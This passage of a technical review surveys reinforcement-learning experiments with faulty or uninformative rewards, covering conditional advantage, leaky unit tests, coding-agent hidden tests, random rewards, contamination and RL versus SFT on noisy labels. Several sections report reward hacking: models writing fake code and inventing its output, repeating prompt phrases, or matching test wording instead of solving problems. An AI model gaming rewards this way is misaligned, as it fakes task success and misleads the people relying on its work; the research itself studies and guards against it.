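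Systematic false positives did lasting damage. Rewarding answers close to the right number led to a plateau, because once nearly every rollout earned a reward, hardly any gradient was left. Rewarding the keyword "Certainly" also led to a plateau, because the model put the word at the start of a mostly correct solution. Rewarding "python" caused a collapse, because the model wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the program's output.

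The model also retains more of its ability after a plateau than after a collapse. Qwen solved 90.0% of the questions within 16 tries after training with the "Certainly" fault, compared with 91.0% after accurate training and 4.0% after training with the "python" fault.

The same outcomes appeared with two other training methods, across three random seeds, and in a shorter run with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3. Language models used as judges can fail in this way too. Gupta and Joshi list several runs in which training drove a model towards empty or formulaic outputs that its judge wrongly approved.

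### Conditional advantage

Why should one keyword be so much worse than another? Egashira and colleagues answer with a quantity they call the conditional advantage of a pattern t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the outputs y that contain t

A*(y) is the advantage that output y would get from an accurate checker. C(t) is therefore positive if outputs with the pattern tend to be better than the others and negative if they tend to be worse.

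The four rollouts A, B, C and D from the first section have correct advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. A phrase that appears only in the right answers, A and D, has a conditional advantage of +1. The value is 0 for a phrase that appears only in A and B, and −1 for one that appears only in the wrong answers, B and C.

They tested the idea on OLMo3-7B with about 60 three-word phrases, training a separate model for each. In every run, the checker accepted any answer containing that run's phrase. The phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs, so "rare" here means around 5%. The table shows the pattern for four of the phrases, and its last column gives the share of answers that were actually correct at the end of training.

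| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases ordinarily appear in worked solutions, so rewarding them also reinforced the reasoning steps in those solutions. This continued until nearly every output contained the rewarded phrase and learning stopped. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt over and over instead of answering.

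"Let me verify" had almost the same negative value but did no harm, because it was rarer. Under such a checker, a right answer without the phrase and a wrong answer with it both get a reward of 1. The reward doesn't favour either, so training mostly reinforces whichever the model samples more often. If right answers are much more common, their share grows first. Once most answers are right, an output with the phrase gets a reward barely above the average, so training does little more to reinforce it.

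The same reasoning suggests why a fault is safer when it occurs only some of the time. When wrong answers containing "python" were rewarded half of the time, both models learned almost as well as with an accurate checker. These answers earned 0.5 on average, while right answers always earned 1. When they were rewarded 80% of the time, the difference was only 0.2, training was much slower, and Qwen began to collapse before recovering from about step 100.

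### Why a low initial error rate is no guarantee

The phrase "reason step by" shows how misleading an initial measurement can be. It appeared in 12.8% of the outputs, so the checker started with a false positive rate of roughly 14% and no false negatives, which makes J about 0.86. A checker that flips 40% of rewards at random has a much worse J of 0.2. Yet models trained with 40% random flips still learned most of what they could, while training with the "reason step by" checker reduced the model to 2% accuracy.

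Egashira and colleagues also modified the checker that accepted answers close to the right number, which had allowed errors in both directions. They halved the accepted range so that only wrong answers on one side of the right number were rewarded. The modified checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse results, especially for OLMo. Their explanation is that errors on both sides leave the right answer in the middle of the rewarded range, whereas a one-sided range pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate.

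The starting model matters as much as the checker. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. When the checker accepted nearly right answers, however, the two base models reached a plateau, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got worse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. It could already produce nearly correct answers, and rewarding those did not train it to give exact ones.

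Conditional advantage explains these outcomes better than an error rate does, but a developer would find it hard to use as a warning. To calculate it, the developer needs correct rewards for a sample of outputs and a guess about which pattern the checker responds to. It also describes the model before training, and training can create patterns that the sample didn't contain.

A more practical remedy is to use an accurate checker occasionally. When one was used on every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. The models still learned to trigger the fault, but once every output triggers it, the faulty checker gives them all the same reward, so only the accurate steps affect the model. Stopping a collapse required the accurate checker on every second step.

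### Incomplete unit tests

Unlike the arithmetic experiments, which used artificial faults, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined natural faults in the tests for MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, so some faulty programs pass. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. The study was preregistered, meaning that its author fixed the main comparisons before collecting the data.

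Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct trained on 250 problems for 400 steps in each of ten runs, five with the original tests and five with the additional tests. Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but this brought no measurable gain in ability. On 292 other problems, scored with the additional tests, the models trained with the additional tests were ahead by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

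That bound offers limited reassurance, because training with either set of tests improved the models by only about 2 points on these problems. When training helps so little, there is little improvement for a faulty reward to reduce, and a loss of 0.75 points would still be more than a third of the gain.

An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones found that 48% were wrong. Most of the rest failed because the additional tests were flawed or the problem statements were unclear.

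Even so, the model didn't learn to exploit them. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Their share didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, either. The untrained models already made the same characteristic mistakes on most of the problems examined, so training preserved existing errors rather than creating new ones.

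Conditional advantage may explain this. Training can reinforce a single keyword that works on every question, but each weak test accepts a different kind of faulty program. On the problem with the most lasting errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. When a right and a wrong program for the same problem both passed, they earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour the wrong one.

In all three model families, sixteen attempts per problem from the untrained model were enough to predict where the false rewards would occur. On the problems this check marked as weak, 46% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the others.

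### Hidden tests for coding agents

Larger software tasks are harder to specify than short Python problems. In these tasks, an agent reads a report of a problem in an existing program, changes the code, and earns a reward if hidden tests pass. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, checked the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of such tasks. Two language models looked for faulty tests, and a suspected fault counted only if running code confirmed it. Of the tasks they judged, 55% had a test that rejected correct changes.

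Unlike the errors in the arithmetic experiments, these false negatives reward the wrong behaviour. In one task, the solution must add a warning whose wording isn't given in the report, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence that the original programmers used. In one group of eight rollouts, all added the warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence passed. Four others failed only that test. GRPO then reinforces matching the wording rather than solving the problem.

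Whether such a fault affects training depends on how often the model passes the task. Faulty tasks that the untrained model never solved made up 11.1% of the GRPO groups but 0.9% of those with unequal rewards. Faulty tasks that it sometimes solved made up 16.6% of the tasks and 19.5% of the groups with unequal rewards. The common precaution of dropping tasks that a model never solves therefore mostly removes faults that don't affect training.

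Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 512 original tasks and on 512 checked tasks of matched difficulty, three times each. The models trained on the checked tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two software benchmarks. Removing the tasks that the model never solved from the original set gave no such gain on average. The checked set also had a larger number of difficult tasks that the model could solve, so fewer misleading rewards may explain only part of the improvement.

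Adding tests to catch false positives made no detectable difference in their experiment, but the new tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, found a benefit from a larger correction. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on tasks whose tests had accepted plausible wrong changes, and strengthening those tests improved its performance on held-out tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, the comparison covered 4,889 tasks but used single runs. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but the result is evidence against treating incomplete tests as harmless.

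### Reconciling "good enough" with "destructive"

In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can lower the final accuracy of a fixed-length run. False positives that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Other recurring errors, which the model can't exploit for easy reward, lower accuracy gradually or do limited harm.

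The review uses this division to explain seemingly conflicting findings. Plesner and colleagues called an imperfect checker good enough, and Lv and colleagues found that RL tolerates many wrong rewards, but Zhu and Kang found noisy data destructive. According to Gupta and Joshi, the first two studies concern random flips, while the third concerns wrong answer keys that follow the model's own mistakes.

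Comparing the losses in accuracy gives this some support. Accuracy fell at a similar rate in Lv and colleagues' experiments and in Zhu and Kang's. But in the worked example earlier in the report, wrong keys on 40% of questions gave a J of 0.57, while flipping 40% of rewards gave 0.20. If that example is at all typical, wrong keys do about as much damage as flipped rewards despite a much higher J, which is what we would expect if recurring errors are more harmful. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and training methods.

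The reconciliation also leaves out two of Zhu and Kang's results. The mistakes in the database dataset came from people rather than the model being trained, yet they still lowered performance by up to 12.1 points. The random whole numbers were unrelated to the model's habits, and they did the most damage. In both cases, as with the habitual mistakes, each wrong key stays the same on every pass. This persistence may therefore matter as much as any match with the model's own errors.

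The boundary between the review's categories is also unclear. Gupta and Joshi place Zhu and Kang's wrong keys among the errors that a model cannot exploit, because no single trick works on every question. But the model earned more reward on the wrong keys than on correct ones. A model can learn many separate wrong answers, and whether it will do so is usually clear only after training. The coding-agent results make the boundary even less clear, because false negatives rewarded irrelevant details in that setting, whereas the review treats them as mostly a loss of signal.

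The evidence for the review's main conclusion is strong in places but narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, often alongside others, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Contamination also makes some Qwen models' scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 hard to interpret. The arithmetic experiments avoid that problem by generating new questions, and they include OLMo. The database experiment includes three large models from other families. For coding agents, Gupta and Joshi found no training studies by September 2026, and the two that have appeared since then both trained Qwen models.

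## Rewards that carry little or no information

If a program rewards each rollout by a coin toss, right and wrong answers get the same reward on average. J is then 0, and by the averaging argument accuracy should not change systematically. But some models improved under such rewards. Since the rewards contained no information about the answers, the improvement must have come from something the models already had. Part of the gain in other experiments with noisy rewards could have the same source.

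### Gains without correct rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the reward between runs. Each batch had 64 mathematics questions with 16 rollouts per question, and there was no KL penalty. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | Rollouts that earn 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
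| Correct answers | Those that match the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | Those that match a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any rollout, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any rollout with something in the answer box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The figure for wrong labels is less reliable, because Zhu and Kang later found that some of those labels were correct.

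Random rewards given with a probability of 70%, 30% or even 0.1% all led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, only about one question in each batch of 64 has a rewarded rollout, and the rest give no gradient.

The gains were smaller on newer questions. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which appeared after the models' training data ended, incorrect and uninformative rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each competition has only 30 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little.

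Lv and colleagues' reward for reasoning phrases also ignored the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B trained with this reward came within six points of the best MATH-500 score it reached with correct rewards, but its score then declined. Unlike a coin toss, this reward favours some rollouts over others, so it can help if the rewarded phrases tend to accompany good reasoning, as in the keyword experiments of the previous section.

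### Why the model matters

Random and wrong-label rewards mostly failed outside the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues found that Llama 3 and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Test-time RL, which rewards agreement with a majority vote, also worked well on Qwen models and often failed on others.

Shao and colleagues trace the difference to habits the models acquired in pretraining. Before RL, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, which the model could not run, so it predicted the output instead. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. To test whether code caused the higher accuracy, the researchers made several models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

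| Model | Answers with code before RL | MATH-500, usual prompt | MATH-500, Python opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 15.2% |

Of these five models, the Python opening helped only the two whose answers with code were already more accurate than their answers without it. It also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which never wrote code before RL, from 3.0% to 13.0%. Random-reward training gradually raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the observed gain.

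The rest of the improvement must have other sources. One possible source is reduced repetition, since Qwen2.5-Math models often repeat themselves and a reward for avoiding this also raised their scores. When the researchers withheld rewards from answers that contained Python code, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-label reward worked as well as before on MATH-500.

With correct rewards, by contrast, the share of answers with code rose sharply at first, then fell as the model became more accurate without code. The model therefore seems to have learned something from correct rewards beyond its existing habit of using code.

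### An understated starting score

Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 68.8% when Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text before each question. Training with random rewards under the usual prompt brought the score to 70.8%, only two points higher.

Formatting may account for part of this. Under the usual prompt, the grading program could read only 78.9% of the model's answers. If the unreadable answers were right as often as the readable ones, making them all readable would add about 13 points, close to the gain from the format reward. That estimate is probably too high, since an answer that breaks off or repeats itself is less likely to be right. Readability also can't be the whole explanation, because another prompt gave a higher score of 55.8% even though the program could read fewer of the answers.

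Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a related problem. The chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, substantially lowered the Qwen models' scores before RL. Much of the apparent gain from RL only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the score it already had without the template.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven widely discussed RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers had understated the starting score, and some of the trained models scored lower than the original model did when it was measured properly.

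A low starting score left the model a lot of room to improve, but it doesn't explain how random rewards could move the model in a useful direction. Researchers have proposed three explanations: clipping, contamination and model strength.

### How clipping can give random rewards a direction

Under random rewards, a token is as likely to have a positive advantage as a negative one. Suppose the advantage is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes on the token's probability cancel on average. Clipping blocks some of these pushes, depending on how far the probability has moved since the model sampled the rollout. With the usual setting of 0.2, the effect is:

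| Current probability ÷ probability at sampling | Push if advantage is +1 | Push if advantage is −1 | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | +1 | blocked | +0.5 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Above 1.2 | blocked | −1 | −0.5 |

On average, clipping therefore pulls a token's probability back when it has moved too far in either direction. Plesner and colleagues derived the same effect for flipped rewards.

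Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. It can't pull down a token that starts at a probability of 85%, because the probability would have to reach 102%, but it can pull the token up if the probability falls below 68%. It pulls down a token that starts at 2% as soon as the probability passes 2.4%. Shao and colleagues argue that over many batches this strengthens whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write code, which usually helps, whereas Llama has no comparable tendency.

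This derivation treats the change in a token's probability as independent of the token's own advantage. In practice, a positive advantage tends to raise the probability and a negative one tends to lower it, so the actual bias may differ in size.

Experiments on clipping have given conflicting results. Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it, and that accuracy did not reliably improve when they prevented clipping. However, two of their three ways of preventing it also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The third only removed clipping from the formula. Its results varied enormously between runs, but some runs reached high accuracy, so a large gain does not require clipping.

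Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same main settings and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That ratio is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it looks, because the unclipped part is random and largely cancels over many steps, while even a small bias adds up if it always points the same way. The training runs are stronger evidence against it.

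Both groups agree that clipping concentrates the model on fewer answers. But Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve both when answers became more varied and when they became less varied. Concentration can also strengthen wrong answers. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on hard problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy drifted without clear improvement.

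Shao and colleagues still offer clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision of their paper. They also warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any real improvement in ability.

### Memorised test questions

If a model saw the test questions and answers in pretraining, training might raise its score by making it recall them more often. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models only the beginning of each question. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote the missing text word for word, and it gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. Given only the first 40%, the Qwen model still answered 41.2% correctly.

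On LiveMathBench, a set of problems from 2025, the same model was given the first 60% of each question. It completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly, so its ability to complete questions was specific to older tests. This is strong evidence of contamination, though it doesn't by itself show that contamination caused the gains from random rewards.

Wu and colleagues then created arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. A program combined whole numbers from 0 to 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into calculations of five or ten steps. For each length they trained on 700 problems and tested on 300. Many answers were long decimals that the model would almost never match exactly, so they used a graded reward for accuracy:

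r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the right one. The original also adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid division by zero. If the right answer is 8,586 and the model gives 8,586.5, the reward is about 0.75.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards and wrong labels gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded as the calculations got longer. Reversing the correct reward quickly destroyed the model's performance.

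Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. The failure of random rewards on new problems supports this conclusion, but the two tests differ in more than contamination. A model may have an underused habit that helps with competition problems but none that helps it calculate long decimals. The graded reward also contains more information than a right-or-wrong score, so the success of correct rewards here might not hold for ordinary RLVR.

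Clipping and contamination could also work together. Wu and colleagues suggest that the tokens of a memorised answer already have high probabilities, so clipping favours them once the model has learned the answer format. In the ten-step calculations, a typical token had a probability of about 50%, which had to fall below 40% or rise above 60% before clipping had any effect.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. As training with wrong-label rewards went on, Qwen's perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the questions, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Qwen's pattern fits recall better than improved reasoning.

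They also copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the original one, layer by layer. Copying them at layers up to 20 restored much of the trained model's accuracy, but the effect dropped sharply at later layers. Llama showed no comparable pattern. They could also raise or lower the Qwen model's performance on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons.

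One weakness is how Yan and colleagues identified memorised questions. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so leaked questions improved by definition. A question could also meet this criterion because the model had learned to format its answer. The truncated-question test and the comparison with other models give some independent support for memorisation. On LiveMathBench, correct, wrong and random rewards produced small gains on the same questions, which Yan and colleagues attribute to formatting and existing abilities.

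### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong. They compare the advantages that right answers would receive under correct rewards with those they receive under random ones. If n of the G rollouts in a group are right, and advantages are rewards minus the group average, the expected loss is

n(G − n) / G

With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. A model that is usually right therefore loses less under random rewards, and its accuracy should fluctuate less during training.

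The formula explains why random rewards may do little harm to a strong model, but not why they would improve it. Under random rewards, the total advantage of the right answers averages zero whether the model is strong or weak. The loss is also 1.75 when only two of the 16 answers are right. Chen and colleagues add that, for a mostly correct model, more of the loss comes from right answers that go unrewarded than from wrong answers that are rewarded. Even so, random rewards don't reinforce right answers on average.

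Their experiments offer better support. Base Llama models usually get worse under random rewards, but a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model improved. In one run without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but then training became unstable and accuracy fell sharply. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains.

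Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against contamination. But they also report that the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so its gain could come from recall. The weak result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is more useful because it suggests that contamination alone is not enough.

### Random rewards on newly generated questions

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) challenges both contamination and model strength as complete explanations. The researchers tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training on newly generated, school-style arithmetic word problems, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

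Mao and colleagues used two saved versions of a model, one from the end of general pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and one from 5 billion tokens later, early in mid-training, which uses selected and more task-focused text. They generated rollouts from each version, assigned random rewards, and trained both versions on the same rollouts and rewards. They ran each combination 16 times.

| Source of rollouts | Version trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
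|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data. Chen and colleagues' formula can't explain this, because it depends only on how many rollouts are right, and that number was the same for both versions. The gain must also depend on what the trained model already knows.

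The best scores are less informative than the means because choosing the best of 16 runs requires checking the test answers, which supplies the information that the random rewards left out.

In ordinary RL, where each version trained on its own new rollouts, the later version gained 26.8 points on average with random rewards. Half of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The earlier version gained only 4.3 points with random rewards but 79.5 with correct ones, so it could learn the task quickly when the reward identified right answers.

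These results are unstable. Across twelve saved versions from mid-training, the average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. This instability may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw no such benefit in the OLMo2 models they tested.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. A mid-training version that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% on real problems if the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, it never scored above 23%. The random tokens can't have taught the model any arithmetic. The instruction probably prompted a way of working that the model already knew, and some training runs happened to strengthen it.

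Mao and colleagues don't identify how this happens, and they note that the model may simply have learned a more reliable way of producing answers. Gupta and Joshi also consider it unresolved whether clipping, contamination or model strength explains the gains, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Contamination remains a good explanation for much of the gain on MATH-500, but it can't explain gains on newly generated problems.

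### Controls for noisy-reward experiments

A model trained with bad rewards may improve because it recalls memorised answers, uses a familiar method more often, or formats its answers so that a program can read them. It can do any of these without learning from the reward which answers are right. Several controls can help distinguish these explanations.

A random-reward run shows how much of a gain requires no information about correctness. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random ones. A hypothetical noisy-reward run that gained 26 points would achieve 89% of the total gain from correct rewards, but only 60% of their additional gain over random rewards. Because random-reward runs vary so much, this control needs to be run several times.

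Testing a model on questions that are newer than its training data, or that a program generates, rules out memorised answers. Even then, the model may improve by making more frequent use of a skill it already has, as OLMo-2 seems to have done.

Testing several model families shows whether a result depends on one family's pretraining. Testing the untrained model with several prompts, and with a grader that accepts different formats, gives a fairer starting score. Small details of grading can also matter. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a study of how much of RL's gain on other subjects is due to answer format, describes how Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code searches the response for a letter if the answer key is a letter and the program hasn't extracted one.

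In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, uninformative rewards produced almost no improvement, so most of the improvement under noisy rewards depended on the information those rewards still carried.

Lv and colleagues' mathematics experiment is weak evidence that noisy rewards can teach new mathematics. Qwen-2.5-7B scored almost as well with 40% of rewards flipped as with none, but failed to learn with 50% flipped, so the small remaining signal mattered. However, their main test was MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues found that this model could complete 21.2% of its questions word for word when given the first 60% of each question. Llama did not show the same tolerance. The reward may therefore have guided Qwen towards methods or answers it already knew.

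## Comparing the two methods on the same corrupted supervision

The experiments described so far each corrupt the training signal of only one method, and they differ in models, tasks and kinds of error. To find out which method tolerates errors better, researchers have to train both with the same faulty supervision.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both methods should start from the same model and train on the same questions with the same errors. The comparison should cover several noise levels, because two methods that perform similarly at 10% noise may differ widely at 50%. Each method also needs a run with correct labels. Otherwise, a higher score for RL might only mean that RL suits the task better, even with correct labels.

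Compute is harder to match. For each question, SFT trains on one reference answer, while RL with groups of eight generates and scores eight answers. RL therefore uses more compute for the same number of passes through the data. Matching compute means that SFT makes many more passes, which give it more chances to memorise wrong labels. A good study at least counts the answers each method trains on and tunes both methods with equal care.

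Yang and colleagues point out that RL reinforces a wrong label only if the model can produce it, so even identical labels give RL and SFT different training signals. In mathematics, RL needs only a final answer while SFT usually needs a worked solution, so researchers must also decide what the wrong working looks like. This second problem doesn't arise in tasks where the label is the whole output.

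Few studies train both methods on the same wrong labels, and even fewer also vary the noise level. The main studies of wrong labels in mathematics and database queries each test only one method. The closest match to these conditions comes from speech recognition.

### Learning from faulty transcripts

Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, trained a small speech model on 54 hours of telephone calls to banks. Its labels were transcripts from Whisper, an existing speech recogniser, in four sizes that make different numbers of mistakes. SFT used each transcript as the target. GRPO sampled four transcripts per clip and rewarded each one for agreeing with the Whisper transcript:

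r = 1 − WER

Word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. The table gives WER as a percentage, and lower is better. The student columns score the student's output against correct transcripts of separate test calls. Before this training, the student's WER was 66.4%.

| Source of the labels | Errors in the labels | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
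|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.4 | 32.1 | 14.1 | 22.8 |
| Whisper Small | 17.2 | 20.2 | 12.7 | 17.4 |
| Whisper Medium | 16.6 | 18.1 | 12.6 | 17.2 |
| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 12.2 | 16.3 |
| Human transcribers | 0 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 9.5 |

SFT was slightly better than GRPO with correct labels, but GRPO was better with every set of faulty labels, and its lead grew as the labels got worse. On average, each extra point of label error added 1.31 points to the student's error rate under SFT and 0.16 under GRPO. GRPO also did better on healthcare and insurance calls, and with labels from three other speech recognisers.

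This happens because subtracting a group's average reward cancels any error that lowers every reward equally. Suppose a caller says ten words, including "close", and the label has "clothes" instead. Four rollouts all write "close" and make 0, 1, 1 and 2 other mistakes. They would earn 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 against a correct transcript, but they earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 against the faulty label. Every reward and the average fall by 0.1, so the advantages don't change. The error affects training only if some rollout also writes "clothes", whereas SFT trains the model to write "clothes" on every pass.

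Kumar and colleagues found that before GRPO, a wrong word from the label appeared in 10% to 30% of rollouts. The student was often wrong, but it seldom made the same errors as Whisper. After training, the SFT model reproduced nearly all the labels' errors. The GRPO model reproduced 68% of them in clips whose label had one error, and 27% in clips with eleven or more. The paper's abstract quotes only the 27%, which is the most favourable case.

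This is good evidence that GRPO tolerated these labels better, though the two methods were not perfectly matched. Both made five passes through the data, but SFT's learning rate was five times GRPO's, and GRPO had a KL penalty and generated four transcripts per clip. GRPO's extra computation is unlikely to explain the result, since it brought no advantage with correct labels. The learning rate could explain more of it, because SFT might have memorised fewer errors at a lower rate.

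The kind of error also matters. With every Whisper model, at least 70% of GRPO's lead over SFT came from words that the SFT model added and nobody had said. Most words in every set of labels were right, so a rollout could earn a high reward by being accurate, whereas a mathematics key with a wrong final answer gives no partial credit for accuracy.

GRPO alone could not work for Hindi, Hebrew, Vietnamese and Serbian. The student had learned only English and wrote every language as English-like sounds, so no rollout came close to the label. It needed some SFT, even on faulty labels, before its rollouts included anything useful for RL to select.

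### Locating buttons and planning steps

A second comparison uses the model's own guesses as labels. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Reliable Negatives*, trained Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images, to find where to click on a screen. The model sampled 16 guesses for each instruction, and the guess whose coordinates it was most confident in became the label. In a related check, about 81% of labels chosen this way were right. SFT trained the model to imitate the label, while GRPO rewarded every guess close to it.

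| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.1% |
| SFT | 84.6% |
| RL, reinforcing only rewarded guesses | 87.2% |
| RL, penalising only unrewarded guesses | 88.5% |
| RL with both | 88.9% |

Liu and colleagues attribute GRPO's 4.3-point lead over SFT to its use of relative advantages, but their other results suggest that the form of the reward matters at least as much. The usual reward treats all guesses within a set distance of the label as equally good, so a label that is slightly off does no harm. When they replaced it with a reward that rose steadily as the guess got closer to the label, accuracy peaked at 87.7% and then dropped to 85.2%, almost the level of SFT. SFT also trains the model to match the label's exact coordinates. Much of GRPO's lead may therefore come from tolerating small errors, which a supervised loss could also be designed to do.

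The study has only one noise level and no run with correct labels. It also uses the same screens for training and testing, which is normal for test-time training but shows little about performance on new screens. SFT used the same settings as RL, including a very low learning rate that may not have suited SFT.

*RECIPE* (2026) covers more noise levels in a third task, predicting the remaining steps of a procedure such as a recipe. The training data combined human-annotated examples with text extracted automatically from instructional videos, in five different proportions. After SFT on only the automatically extracted examples, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 13.7 on a test of unfamiliar tasks, down from 23.1 before training. After RL on only those examples, it scored within 3.4 points of what it achieved after RL on only human-annotated ones.

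However, the faulty text was the target in SFT but only part of the prompt in RL, where a separate reward scored the model's output. SFT also did badly with human annotations alone, apparently because the model had never seen the messier prompts used in the test. The experiment shows the benefit of a reward that doesn't depend on the faulty text, not tolerance of a faulty reward.

### What one-sided experiments leave open

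Other studies mainly report results for only one of the two methods. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Exploitation*, ran GRPO at seven noise levels on two image tasks: clicking on the right part of a screen and naming the breed of a cat or dog. In their main results, they compare versions of GRPO with one another.

| Wrong labels | Screen task | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 70.6% | 59.2% |
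| 0% | 82.2% | 70.7% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| 50% | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 71.0% | 54.7% |

With half of the labels wrong, the model kept about half of its gain on screens and four fifths of its gain on pets. There are 37 pet breeds and the wrong labels were random, so at 50% noise each wrong breed gets only 1.4% of the labels for images of a given breed. An ideal SFT fit would therefore also put the right breed first. Without an SFT run on the same images, the result doesn't show that RL is more tolerant of noise than SFT.

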